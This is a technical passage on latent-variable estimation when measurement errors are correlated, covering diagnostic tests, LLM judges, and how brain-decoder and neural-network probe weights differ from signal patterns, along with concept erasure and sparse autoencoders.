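### Three continuous indicators

Continuous readouts obey a similar rule. In a one-factor model, each readout, or indicator, is a multiple of the hidden variable f plus an error of its own:

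x1 = λ1 f + e1

The multiplier λ1 is called the loading, and f has variance 1 by convention. If the errors are independent, the covariance between indicators 1 and 2 is s12 = λ1λ2. Two indicators supply one covariance for two loadings, which is not enough. Three indicators supply three, and the other two loadings cancel:

λ1² = s12 · s13 / s23

Suppose the three readouts each have variance 1, with correlations s12 = 0.72, s13 = 0.63 and s23 = 0.56. Then λ1² is 0.81, and the loadings are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7.

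Suppose that all three true loadings are 0.6, so that every correlation should be 0.36, but that indicators 1 and 2 share an error that raises s12 to 0.72. The rule gives loadings of 0.85 for those two and 0.42 for the third, so the estimates are too high for the indicators that share an error and too low for the independent one. If all three share the error equally, the estimates rise together and none stands out. Three readouts from the earlier shared-error model, with pairwise correlations of 0.98, would each get a loading of 0.99, but the factor would be s + c, the signal plus the shared error.

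### Two tests that always agree

Suppose two tests for an infection are given to a large population, and both are positive for the same 30% of people and negative for the other 70%. This could happen because 30% are infected and both tests are perfect, or because only 10% are infected and both tests also react to a harmless antibody carried by another 20%, who are healthy.

| Per 100 people | Perfect tests | Tests that react to a harmless antibody |
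|---|---|---|
| Infected, positive on both | 30 | 10 |
| Healthy, positive on both | 0 | 20 |
| Healthy, negative on both | 70 | 70 |

Both accounts predict the same test results. Assuming conditional independence would rule out the antibody, because two tests that independently gave false positives in 20 of 90 healthy people would disagree on about 31 of the 90. If the tests never disagree and their errors are independent, they must be either always right or always wrong. So anyone who assumes independence will conclude that the tests are perfect, even though complete agreement is also a good reason to suspect that they share a mechanism.

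Extra data of the same kind would not expose the mistake. A third test that reacted to the same antibody would again be positive for the same 30%, and the seven frequencies would fit seven unknowns with a prevalence of 30%. In a second population with a true prevalence of 40% and the same rate of antibodies among the healthy, 53% would test positive on every test, and the calculation would return a prevalence of 53%. The tests uniquely identify whether a person has either the infection or the antibody, and the mistake is to interpret this as infection alone.

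### What dependence does to the estimates

To allow for dependence between two tests, Dendukuri and Joseph add one unknown for the ill and one for the healthy:

P(both positive, given ill) = Se1 Se2 + d1

P(both positive, given healthy) = (1 − Sp1)(1 − Sp2) + d0

Here Se and Sp are the sensitivities and specificities, and d1 and d0 are the covariances between the tests in each group. In the antibody example, d0 is 2/9 − (2/9)², or about 0.17.

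| Design | Free frequencies | Unknowns, independent errors | Unknowns, dependent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tests, one population | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Two tests, two populations | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Three tests, one population | 7 | 7 | 9 or more |

The count of 9 parameters assumes that only one pair of the three tests is dependent, and the count of 8 assumes that dependence is the same in both populations. In *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) also conclude that the data no longer give a unique estimate once the model includes a term for dependence between tests that share a biological principle.

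Dependence between tests is common. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* mentions tests that measure the same biomarker, and illnesses in which every test works better on severe cases. Among the refugees, a heavier infection would make worms easier to find and might also strengthen the antibody response. If the two tests are assumed to be independent, combining the table with expert opinion about them gives a median prevalence estimate of 76%. When Dendukuri and Joseph allowed for dependence, they obtained 85% or 82%, depending on how they modelled it. With the covariances at their largest possible values, the estimates rose to 91% and 95%.

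Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, reanalysed data on melioidosis, a bacterial infection, from 320 feverish patients in northeast Thailand. Each patient had a bacterial culture and four antibody tests. Keddie and colleagues assumed that culture never gives a false positive and varied where the antibody tests' errors could be correlated.

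| Estimate (%) | No dependence | Among the ill | Among the healthy | In both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of culture | 61 | 60 | 74 | 67 |
| Specificity of the haemagglutination test | 87 | 84 | 75 | 76 |
| Specificity of the rapid IgG test | 76 | 74 | 62 | 65 |

Five tests give 31 free frequencies, far more than the ten unknowns of the independence model, so here the data can show whether that model is wrong. The model fit poorly, predicting that all five tests would be positive in 49 patients when they were positive in 69. The model with dependence in both groups predicted 65. But the three models with dependence fit the data almost equally well, even though their estimates of the sensitivity of culture were 60%, 74% and 67%. The data are therefore good evidence that the errors are dependent, but much weaker evidence about the form of the dependence.

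Keddie and colleagues also simulated data for which they knew the tests' true accuracies. When the antibody tests' errors were correlated among the ill but the model assumed independence, the 95% interval for the specificity of culture contained the true value in only 8% of the simulations. Treating culture as a perfect gold standard was worse, because it never gave the right accuracy for culture and it lowered the estimated specificity of the antibody tests by 10 to 20 percentage points. The independence model may therefore be preferable to treating an imperfect test as perfect, even though its estimates can be badly wrong.

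### What can replace independence

Even a partial reference standard can distinguish between the two explanations in the antibody example. If doctors take a random sample of 30 people who tested positive on both tests and examine them with a slow but reliable method, they should find 30 infections if the tests are perfect and about 10 if the antibody is responsible. But doctors usually seek confirmation only for people with at least one positive result, as Walter notes in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited*. Such follow-up provides no information about infected people whom both tests miss.

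A reference standard can also greatly reduce the number of samples needed. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* simulated trials of a test for tuberculosis in cattle, using Hui and Walter's method with two populations of equal size. Estimating a sensitivity of 70% to within about five percentage points took 50,000 samples. About 320 animals already known to be infected would give the same precision.

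Researchers can instead choose tests that fail for different reasons, such as one that detects the parasite itself and one that detects antibodies. This makes shared errors less likely, though severity can still affect both tests. But the tests may not measure the same thing. Dendukuri, Hadgu and Wang, in *Modeling Conditional Dependence Between Diagnostic Tests Due To Multiple Latent Variables*, argue that tests based on different biological phenomena measure different hidden variables, each of which is an indicator of the disease. Someone who has recovered may have antibodies but no parasites, and whether that person counts as a case depends on how the disease is defined. Janes and Pepe therefore argue that assumptions about dependence require a clear clinical definition of the disease as well as knowledge of how the tests work.

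When only two tests are available, researchers usually add prior information. Dendukuri and Joseph asked specialists in tropical medicine for plausible ranges for each sensitivity and specificity, and used them to weight the solutions that fit the table. The specialists were least certain about the specificity of serology. A pessimistic range of 35% to 70% gave a 95% interval for the prevalence of 53% to 99%, and an optimistic range of 70% to 100% gave an interval of 76% to 99%. Because the test results do not identify the prevalence, the specialists' opinions would still affect the estimate even with an unlimited number of refugees.

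A more cautious approach is to report bounds. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, give a simple version. If a test has a sensitivity of at least a and a specificity of at least b, and a share m of people test positive, then the prevalence p satisfies

(m + b − 1)/b ≤ p ≤ m/a

The upper bound holds because the share of ill people who test positive is at least a. The lower bound holds because the share of healthy people who test positive is at most 1 − b. In the antibody example, m is 0.30. If the sensitivity is at least 90% and the specificity at least 75%, the prevalence lies between 7% and 33%, a range that includes both accounts. These bounds hold however strongly the tests' errors are correlated, because they use each test's accuracy separately.

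### When the tests are classifiers

The same methods apply when several classifiers, or several language models acting as judges, label items whose true labels nobody knows. The standard method is Dawid and Skene's, from 1979. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) explains that this method estimates the share of items in each class and a confusion matrix for each judge, which lists how often the judge gives each label to items of each true class. For yes-or-no labels, the matrix is equivalent to the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The method assumes that the judges' errors are independent given an item's true class.

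The calculation starts from provisional labels, such as the majority vote, and estimates each classifier's error rates as if those labels were correct. It then uses the error rates to recalculate the probability of each label, and repeats both steps until the results settle. The probability that an item belongs to class k is proportional to

(share of class k) × (each classifier's probability of giving its label to an item of class k, multiplied together)

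Suppose the classes are equally common, two classifiers are right 70% of the time and a third is right 95% of the time. If the two weaker classifiers output yes and the third outputs no, the probability of yes is only 22%, so the method outputs no despite the majority.

This is an advantage over counting votes when the errors are independent. But if two of three classifiers are copies of each other, the best-fitting solution that assumes independent errors takes their shared answer as the truth, gives both perfect accuracy and counts every disagreement as an error by the third. A mirror-image solution, with the two labels swapped, fits equally well. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* chooses the solution that agrees more with the majority vote, which assumes that the majority is right more often than wrong.

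*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the method to combine the labels of two language models. With two classifiers and one population, there are more unknowns than free frequencies, however many classes there are. The study took its starting values from 400 items labelled by people and built in an expectation that the classifiers are mostly right, so the answer must depend partly on these choices.

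Asking one model the same question many times provides less information than the same number of independent answers would. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that repeated answers about the same item were strongly correlated for every model and prompt it examined, and that a statistical model that ignored this correlation gave biased and overconfident estimates. The paper adds one parameter to account for the correlation. The estimates then rely on the assumed shape of the variation between items, which partly replaces the assumption of independence.

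Chen and colleagues drop the independence assumption because language models share training text, benchmarks and training methods. They prove that without some restriction that separates the two classes, the readouts are compatible with any prevalence from 0 to 100%. This is because the classifiers might answer in exactly the same way for positive and negative items, in which case any mixture of the two would produce the same data. Assuming that positive items get at least as many positive answers as negative items does not help, because the numbers could still be equal.

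They illustrate the problem with 1,000 responses that experts had judged toxic or not, and labels from three language models of 2023. All three models wrongly flagged 4.3% of the non-toxic responses. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.3%. All three missed 14.2% of the toxic responses, compared with the 4.5% that independence would imply. The frequencies that Chen and colleagues publish are enough to work out what the independence model would have concluded, using the three-test formulas above:

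| | Expert labels (%) | Independence model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of responses that are toxic | 65.0 | 51.4 |
| Sensitivity of GPT-4 | 79.5 | 96.6 |
| Sensitivity of GPT-4 Turbo | 66.2 | 86.6 |
| Sensitivity of Claude-2 | 34.5 | 42.9 |

The values in the right-hand column reproduce the frequencies of all eight patterns of answers, so the fit does not show that anything is wrong. The fitted model overestimates every sensitivity, largely because it counts as non-toxic most of the toxic responses that all three models missed.

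The bounds are weaker but correct. From the expert labels, Chen and colleagues estimated with high confidence that GPT-4 has a sensitivity of at least 75.5% and a specificity of at least 82.3%. GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of the responses as toxic, so the true share must be between 46.8% and 74.4%. Adding the labels from the other two models did not narrow this range.

Accuracies measured on one set of items may not hold for another. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's error rates can depend on the material it reads, so researchers cannot in general carry them over from one AI agent to another. In the toxicity data, all three models answered "toxic" for 44.4% of a separate set of 28,194 responses, but for only 26.2% of the responses that experts had judged toxic in the smaller set. Even if every response in the larger set were toxic, the old error rates could not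 produce 44.4%, so the models must have behaved differently on the new material.

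## Brain decoding and why a decoder's weights do not show the signal

Neuroscientists who decode brain recordings usually have true labels, which are often missing when researchers compare diagnostic tests or language-model judges. The neuroscientists designed the task, so they know which picture a volunteer saw or which hand the volunteer moved. But they don't know the forward map, meaning how the brain signal for that picture or movement shows up in the recording.

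An electroencephalogram (EEG) measures voltages at dozens of electrodes on the scalp. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood supply that follow neural activity across thousands of small blocks of tissue called voxels. Each electrode or voxel is a channel. The channels are strongly correlated. In EEG, this is partly because current from one source spreads through the head and reaches many electrodes. A linear decoder is a linear probe that takes channels instead of activations as input.

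Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that a decoder can give a large weight to a channel with no signal and a small weight to a channel with a lot of signal. This doesn't matter to someone building a brain-computer interface for a paralysed patient, who only needs accurate outputs. It matters a great deal to a surgeon, who needs to know where the signal is to decide where it is safe to cut.

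Their simplest example is the reference model from earlier, x1 = s + d and x2 = d, where d could be the patient's heartbeat. The best weights for recovering s are (1, −1), which are equal in size even though only x1 contains any signal.

In their second example, the channel with no signal gets the larger weight, and that weight is positive. Channel 1 averages 1.5 in one condition and −1.5 in the other, while channel 2 averages zero in both. The noise in the two channels is negatively correlated, and the best weights are proportional to (1, 2). The decoder's output correlates with the condition at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for channel 1 alone and 0.04 for channel 2 alone. Misleading weights can also arise across time. A decoder that compares activity before and after a stimulus may give a large weight to the period before it, when the brain could not yet have responded.

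### From filter to pattern

Haufe and colleagues call the decoder's weights a filter, because their job is to extract the signal and suppress everything else. The pattern describes the opposite direction, from the signal to the channels. Let w be the filter and ŝ = w'x its output. The pattern a is the list of numbers in

x = a ŝ + ε

where the remainder ε must be uncorrelated with ŝ, so that everything in the channels that varies linearly with the output belongs to the first term. This condition is enough to determine a. Taking the covariance of both sides with ŝ gives

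Cov(x, ŝ) = a Var(ŝ)

Since ŝ is w'x, the left side equals Σx w, where Σx is the covariance matrix of the channels, with signal and noise together. The variance of ŝ is w'Σx w, so

a = Σx w / (w'Σx w)

Each entry of the pattern is the slope from a regression of one channel on the decoder's output. The slope is the average change in that channel when the output rises by one unit.

For the reference model, let S be the variance of s and D the variance of d. The covariance matrix has the rows (S + D, D) and (D, D). Multiplying it by the filter (1, −1) gives S + D − D = S for the first channel and D − D = 0 for the second. The filter's output is s, which has variance S, so dividing by S gives the pattern (1, 0). The second example also has a pattern proportional to (1, 0), even though its filter is (1, 2). Filter and pattern point the same way if the channels are uncorrelated and equally variable,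 which is hardly ever true of brain recordings.

When labels are available, the pattern can be calculated without a decoder. Ordinary least squares sets the filter to Σx⁻¹ Cov(x, y), where y is the label. Multiplying by Σx leaves Cov(x, y), the covariance of each channel with the label. For two equally common conditions coded as 1 and −1, this is half the difference between the average recordings in the two conditions. The difference-of-means probe is therefore the pattern for the least-squares probe. Converting a filter to a pattern is more useful for methods that separate a recording into components without labels, or for finding out what an existing decoder's output corresponds to.

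### Tests on simulated and real recordings

Haufe and colleagues simulated 64 channels arranged in a square grid. The signal appeared in the upper-left and lower-left corners, and a much stronger disturbance in the upper-left and upper-right corners. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 measurements each, trained logistic-regression decoders on them, and compared several estimates with the true pattern.

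| Estimate | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Filter, no regularisation | 0.44 |
| Filter, penalty that favours few non-zero weights | 0.65 |
| Filter, penalty on squared weights | 0.76 |
| Correlation of each channel with the label | 0.87 |
| Patterns converted from the filters | 0.96–0.99 |

The covariance of each channel with the label did as well as the converted patterns. The correlation did worse because it divides by the channel's total variation, so the signal looked weak in the upper-left corner, where the disturbance was strong. All the filters had large weights in the upper-right corner, which contained no signal. These weights were so stable across datasets that they would have passed a significance test, but such a test establishes only that the decoder uses a channel.

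Regularisation moved the filters closer to the pattern here, but it does not reliably make weights interpretable. A filter with few non-zero weights may extract a signal that reaches many channels, and a filter may also use many non-zero weights to extract a signal that reaches only one channel.

The conversion was bound to do well on the simulated data, given enough of it, because the data came from a linear forward model. Haufe and colleagues also ran a harder test on a real EEG recording, made with 59 electrodes while a volunteer sat in a parked car for five minutes with his eyes closed. They extracted the five components with the clearest alpha rhythm, an oscillation at 8 to 13 cycles per second, and tried to explain each one by a single current source inside a realistic model of the head. The best-fitting source correlated with the patterns at 0.96 to 0.98 but with the filters at only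 0.27 to 0.56. The sources fitted to the patterns were also in the motor and visual areas, where earlier research had located such rhythms.

Standard software for EEG analysis now includes the conversion. *Linear Modeling of Neurophysiological Responses to Speech and Other Continuous Stimuli* recommends using the converted weights only for interpretation. They may not be the best weights for predicting how the brain will respond to new stimuli.

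### Explanation methods and suppressors

Many methods for explaining machine-learning models score how important each input feature is to a prediction. Channel 2 in the reference model is a suppressor, and it makes a good test case because the right answer is known. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the scores that several popular methods would give it. In their model, feature 1 contains the class label plus noise, feature 2 contains only noise, and the two noises have correlation c and standard deviations s1 and s2. The best classifier gives the features weights in the ratio

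1 : −c s1/s2

so the suppressor has no weight when the noises are uncorrelated, and its weight grows with the correlation. For noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, their formulas and the conversion above give the following values. The rows have different scales, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Method | Feature 1 (signal) | Feature 2 (suppressor) |
|---|---|---|
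| Weight | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Rise in squared error when the weight is set to zero ("pixel flipping") | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Rise in squared error when the feature's values are shuffled | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Pattern | 1.42 | 0 |

Only the pattern gives the suppressor a score of zero. Wilming and colleagues report similar results from an earlier experiment, in which most explanation methods highlighted suppressors in synthetic data whose important features were known.

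Whether this counts as a failure depends on what "important" means. Wilming and colleagues tentatively define a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the target, and on that definition every method in the table except the pattern fails. But the classifier does rely on feature 2, and its predictions get worse without it, so pixel flipping correctly identifies what the classifier uses. The distinction is clearer for probes, because the researcher trained the probe and it is not part of the network. A large weight on a unit shows how the probe reaches its answer, but it is poor evidence that the unit represents the property.

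### Two probes for the same property

Logistic regression produces a filter, and a difference of means is a pattern. Two researchers who probe the same network for the same property with these two methods can therefore find quite different directions. They may still report nearly the same accuracy, because accuracy depends only on the readouts. Suppose one unit has a variance of 1 and another, unrelated unit has a variance of 0.01. The weights (1, 0) and (1, 1) point 45 degrees apart, but their readouts correlate at 0.995 because the second unit varies so little.

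Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, compared the two methods on image classifiers. They inserted artificial concepts into images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions or extra brightness in X-rays of hands. They then ran each image with and without the concept and took the change in activation as the true direction. Across three datasets and all 13 convolutional layers of one network, a linear classifier separated the images better, but the difference of means was closer to the true direction. This definition favours the difference of means, which is itself an average change in activation, but it is still the relevant one for learning what the concept does to the activations.

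Pahde and colleagues also point out that the filter depends on the units of measurement. Multiplying one activation by 1,000 increases its entry in the pattern by the same factor but shrinks its weight in an unregularised filter.

How much the two probes' directions differ also depends on the number of training examples. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained both kinds of probe to detect 148 kinds of object, such as cars and dogs, from the activations of ResNet-50. With 50 images of the object and 50 without it, the logistic-regression probes averaged 82.9% accuracy on new images and the difference-of-means probes 80.4%, although their directions clearly differed. With only ten training examples, the directions were almost identical. A likely reason is that ten examples provide very little information about which noise to cancel.

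In all 148 cases, logistic regression classified every training image correctly, because the activations have far more dimensions than there were images. Many directions separate the training images perfectly, so the training data do not identify a single best filter. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that different fitting algorithms produced noticeably different weights. The difference of means avoids this problem because there is only one way to calculate it.

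### What remains after removing a direction

Researchers sometimes remove a probe's direction from the activations in order to erase a property. If u is the direction, with length 1, they replace each activation h with h − (u'h)u. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, work out what is left. They write an activation as

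h = (unwanted concept) × v + (other concept) × v_c + noise

and assume that the unwanted concept varies independently of everything else in the data used to find its direction. The pattern is then v, and the filter is proportional to Σ⁻¹v, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The filter turns away from v to avoid the noise and any part of v that overlaps with the other concept.

A linear readout can detect the concept only if the concept covaries with the activations, and that covariance points along v. Removing v from the activations reduces the covariance to zero, so no linear readout can do better than chance. Removing the filter's direction instead leaves the part of v outside that direction, which another linear readout can use.

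Haufe and colleagues' second example shows how much can remain. Its filter (1, 2) and pattern (1, 0) are 63 degrees apart. With normally distributed noise and the variances they chose, the accuracies are:

| Direction | Accuracy of its readout | Best linear accuracy after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter (1, 2) | 99% | 90% |
| Pattern (1, 0) | 93% | 50% |

There is only one signal here, and it is entirely in the first unit. A researcher who removed the filter and trained a second probe would find that it still worked 90% of the time, and might wrongly conclude that the network stores the property twice. The second probe's weights are proportional to (2, −1), and its noise has a correlation of 0.56 with the noise in the first probe's readout. By Valassi and Chierici's rule, a second measurement adds nothing to the better one at exactly this correlation. Two probes at right angles can therefore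 both work well without providing two independent pieces of evidence.

Fel and colleagues conclude that the filter is the better direction for detecting a concept and the pattern is the better one for changing or erasing it. In a sparse autoencoder, the encoder works as a filter by calculating how active each dictionary direction is. The decoder contains the patterns and adds the directions back together.

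### When the pattern is misleading

The pattern gives a suppressor a score of zero because the suppressor is unrelated to the hidden variable. A confound is related to it, so the pattern includes it. Suppose that the activations move along a when the hidden variable s changes and along b when a confound k changes. If s and k both have variance 1 and their correlation is r, a difference of means or a covariance with s returns

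a + r b

Suppose channel 1 measures s perfectly, channel 2 measures only k, and r is 0.6. The pattern is (1, 0.6), while the least-squares filter is (1, 0). In this case the filter shows more accurately where s is. If channel 1 were noisy, the filter would also give channel 2 some weight, because k would help predict s.

The image probes in *Probing the Probes* suggest that confounds are common. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues collected images in which a probe had wrongly detected an object, such as roads without cars, and trained a new logistic-regression probe with these images as its positive examples. Although none of these examples contained the object, the new probes detected it with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the original probes. The original and new probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right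 angle.

They also tested the probes on images after replacing the background with a random one. Accuracy fell from 82.9% to 55.1% for logistic regression and from 80.4% to 53.5% for the difference of means, where guessing would give 50%. Pasted backgrounds look unnatural, which may explain some of the drop but probably not most of it, because probes trained to mark where the object is in the image fell only from 63.3% to 59.0%.

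Using the pattern instead of the filter therefore did not help with confounds, and it may make them harder to remove. If a confound is present in 99 of 100 positive examples, the one exception barely changes the average, but a classifier can adjust its weights to fit it. The logistic-regression probes continued to improve with more training images, while the difference-of-means probes did not.

Better data can remove a confound the researcher knows about. To find the direction for a picture's background, Fel and colleagues used 64 birds and showed each one on both land and water. Both averages included the same birds, so subtracting one average from the other cancelled them out. Natural recordings rarely allow this. Haufe and colleagues note that two brain processes may be correlated because the brain activates them together or because the experiment's stimuli do, and that no analysis of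 the recording can distinguish these cases.

Using the pattern also requires assuming that the hidden variable moves the activations along a fixed direction. This assumption has a physical basis in EEG, because the voltages from different sources add linearly at the electrodes. For a neural network, it is a hypothesis about how the network represents information. Suppose a unit has the same average activation for true and false statements but varies more for false ones. The difference of means at that unit is zero, so removing the pattern leaves this information in place, and a non-linear probe could still use it.

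A pattern converted from a filter describes the decoder's output, which may not be the variable the researcher had in mind. If the decoder leaves some noise in its output, channels that contain only that noise will appear in the pattern. The problem is more serious in the two-readout models from earlier. The signal model and the shared-error model have the same covariance matrix, and the conversion uses only that matrix and the weights. The pattern for the average of the two readouts is therefore (1, 1) in both models, whether the average mostly follows the signal or the shared error.

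In a brain experiment, task labels help to distinguish these cases. They help less with a probe meant to read what a language model takes to be true, because the difference of means then gives the direction in which activations vary with actual truth and with anything else that differs between the true and false sentences in the training set.

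## Concept probes when the concepts themselves are correlated

To measure how much a confound distorts a probe, researchers need to know the concepts' true values and control the correlation between them. Natural text rarely allows either. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee et al., 2025) therefore uses generated sentences and raises the correlation between two concepts step by step. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher et al., 2026) uses generated images and altered photographs to study how much of a network's activity belongs to each of several correlated concepts.

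### Sentences with four known concepts

Mueller and colleagues wrote a grammar that builds English sentences from templates and word lists. Every sentence has a known voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is labeled active, present, positive and science. They generated 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing, and ran them through two language models, Pythia-70M and the much larger Gemma-2-2B, without changing either model.

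The four concepts are uncorrelated by default. To correlate two of them, the researchers added science sentences with positive sentiment, in steps up to a stated correlation of 1.0. At each step they trained probes and several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations. The concepts stayed uncorrelated in the test sentences. A "science" probe that detects positive wording instead of science would score well on the correlated training sentences but fail on the test sentences, where two thirds of the science sentences are neutral or negative.

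### The mean correlation coefficient

Their main measure is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). For each concept, they pick the autoencoder feature whose activation correlates most strongly with the labels on the training sentences, then compute its correlation with the labels on the test sentences. The MCC is the average of these test correlations over the concepts. For a concept with more than two values, such as domain, they treat each value as a separate yes-or-no label and average the results first. A probe has only one readout, so they use that in place of a selected feature.

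An MCC of 1 would mean that every concept has a feature that is a rescaled copy of it. Even a very good probe falls short of this, because its score varies continuously while the label takes only two values. Suppose the two classes are equally common and their scores are normally distributed, with means four standard deviations apart. The best cut-off classifies 97.7% of the inputs correctly, but the correlation between score and label is only 0.89.

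The MCC can also be too high. Suppose one feature responds equally to two concepts that have the same variance and a correlation of r. Its correlation with either concept is

√((1 + r)/2)

This correlation is 0.71 when the concepts are unrelated but 0.97 when r is 0.9, so a feature that mixes two concepts can look like a nearly perfect copy of each. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) proves that the MCC approaches 1 for highly correlated concepts even when the features remain mixed. It also shows that random features inflate the MCC when there are many features and few examples, because the largest of many chance correlations can be considerable. The largest chance correlation grows roughly as √(2 log m / n) for m features and n examples. With 10,000 features, that gives 0.14 for 1,000 examples and 0.43 for 100.

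Mueller and colleagues avoid most of this problem by using a separate test set. Its sentences have no built-in correlation between concepts, and a feature that scored best on the training sentences by chance has no advantage on new ones. Correlation in the training sentences can still affect which feature they choose, but a feature that mixes concepts will score low on the test set.

### What happened as the correlation rose

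Probes had the highest MCC of all the methods up to a correlation of 0.9. Their scores were steady up to a correlation of about 0.5, then declined. In a second experiment, which correlated past tense with passive voice, probes again did best, but their scores dropped sharply starting at a correlation of 0.9. Most autoencoders scored well below the probes, so Mueller and colleagues recommend supervised methods when the concepts are known in advance.

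A moderate correlation may have done little harm because a probe can ignore sentiment if the activations contain a clear signal for science, as the least-squares filter did in the earlier example of a confound. As the correlation rises, using sentiment as well increases the loss on fewer training sentences. Variance inflation is probably not the full explanation, since the factor is 1.3 at a correlation of 0.5 and only 5.3 at 0.9, which a training set of this size could compensate for. Regularisation may also contribute, since the software that fitted the probes normally penalises squared weights, which favours an even split between the two signals, as it did for u and v.

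The sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) was the exception. Its MCC remained steady as the correlation rose to 1.0. However, Mueller and colleagues trained the SSAEs on the last layer of each model and the other autoencoders on a middle layer. They acknowledge this confound but report that the other types tended to do worse on the last layer in pilot experiments.

The value 1.0 seems to mean that the training data contain no neutral or negative science sentences, not that "science" and "positive" always occur together. According to the paper's description of the data, sentiment remains evenly distributed outside science, so a third of the news and fantasy sentences are positive even when every science sentence is. If the domains are equally common, the ordinary correlation between the two concepts would then be 0.58.

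### Why completely correlated concepts cannot be separated

Suppose that they did always occur together. Let a be the direction in which activations move when the domain is science and b the direction for positive sentiment. If z1 and z2 are the values of the two concepts, the activation is

h = a z1 + b z2 + noise

If z1 and z2 are always equal, this becomes (a + b) z1 + noise. The data then determine only the sum of the two directions, just as weighing the full jar gave only the total weight of jar and jam. Adding any vector to a and subtracting it from b leaves the fit unchanged. Requiring a and b to be perpendicular would not identify them either, because infinitely many perpendicular pairs have the same sum.

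Mueller and colleagues make this point in a footnote, and add that in theory a couple of examples in which the concepts differ are enough. A neutral science sentence, for example, contains a without b. In practice, noise in those few examples limits how accurately anyone can estimate the two directions.

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, designed the SSAE to exploit such differences without concept labels. Instead of single activations, it takes the difference between the activations for two texts. In their example, one text describes a frame as pretty, pink, round and matte, and the other describes a frame as ugly, grey, round and metallic. Three attributes change. If the network encodes concepts linearly, everything that stays the same cancels, leaving

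change in activation = A × (changes in the concepts)

where each column of A is the direction for one concept. The SSAE learns to reconstruct the change in activation from as few concept changes as possible.

Their proof has two stages. The first shows that reconstruction alone identifies the concept changes only up to an invertible linear mixture, so the learned features could be the sum and the difference of science and sentiment. This stage assumes that the encoding is linear, that different combinations of concept changes produce different changes in activation, and that the data are varied enough. In the second stage, the preference for few changes rules out the mixtures, provided that, for any two concepts, each changes in some pairs where the other stays fixed.

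To see how the last condition works, suppose that a third of the pairs differ only in domain, a third only in sentiment, and a third in both by unrelated amounts. Describing the pairs by domain and sentiment takes 1.33 non-zero numbers per pair on average, while describing them by the sum and difference of the two takes 2, so the simpler description is the correct one. If both concepts changed in every pair by unrelated amounts, each description would need two numbers, and preferring the simpler one would not identify the correct one. If both always changed by the same amount, one merged feature would be simpler than the two correct ones, so this preference would lead to the wrong answer.

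Two concepts can therefore be strongly correlated and still satisfy the condition. This appears to be the case even at the highest setting in the sentence experiment, where two news sentences can differ only in sentiment, and a positive science sentence and a positive news sentence can differ only in domain. The steady MCC is consistent with the theory, but it isn't evidence that an SSAE could separate two concepts that always appear together, since those concepts would violate the condition. The experiment also matches the theory only approximately, because Joshi and colleagues assume that concepts shift by continuously varying amounts, and labels such as past and present are discrete.

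### A sample-size condition

The theory behind the SSAE assumes unlimited data. Huang (2025), in *Spectral Identifiability for Interpretable Probe Geometry*, proposes a condition for finite samples. It uses the matrix Γ, the average of hh', whose eigenvectors are the directions in which the activations vary most and whose eigenvalues measure how much they vary. The researcher keeps the top k directions. The gap is the difference between the eigenvalue of the last direction kept and that of the first one dropped. If Δ is the error in estimating Γ from the sample, then

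sine of the angle between the estimated and true sets of directions ≤ Δ / gap

Δ must be smaller than the gap. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, halving the gap quadruples the number of examples needed.

For two correlated concepts, the answer depends on k, the number of directions kept. Let a and b be perpendicular and of length 1, with a little equal noise in every direction, and let both concepts have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r. Apart from the noise, the eigenvalue is 1 + r for the direction the concepts share and 1 − r for the direction in which they differ. If both directions are kept, the gap is 1 − r. Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.9 shrinks that gap from 0.5 to 0.1 and requires about 25 times as many examples. If only the shared direction is kept, the gap is 2r, so the condition becomes easier to satisfy as r increases, even though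 the concepts become harder to separate.

Huang calculates Γ without labels, so the condition can indicate that a set of directions is stable, but not that one of them corresponds to the concept of science. Huang tested it only on synthetic data from normal and heavy-tailed distributions, with 100 to 1,000 examples. Huang also explains how to apply it to real networks but reports no results from one.

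### One concept in ten features, and several concepts moved by one

The MCC allows each concept only one feature. To find out whether this misses anything, Mueller and colleagues trained probes that could use only a limited number of autoencoder features. For most types of autoencoder, performance levelled off at about ten features per concept, though the simplest type was still improving between 10 and 50. By other measures, most features were useful for predicting only one concept. So the autoencoders usually split a concept across many features but rarely mixed concepts within a feature.

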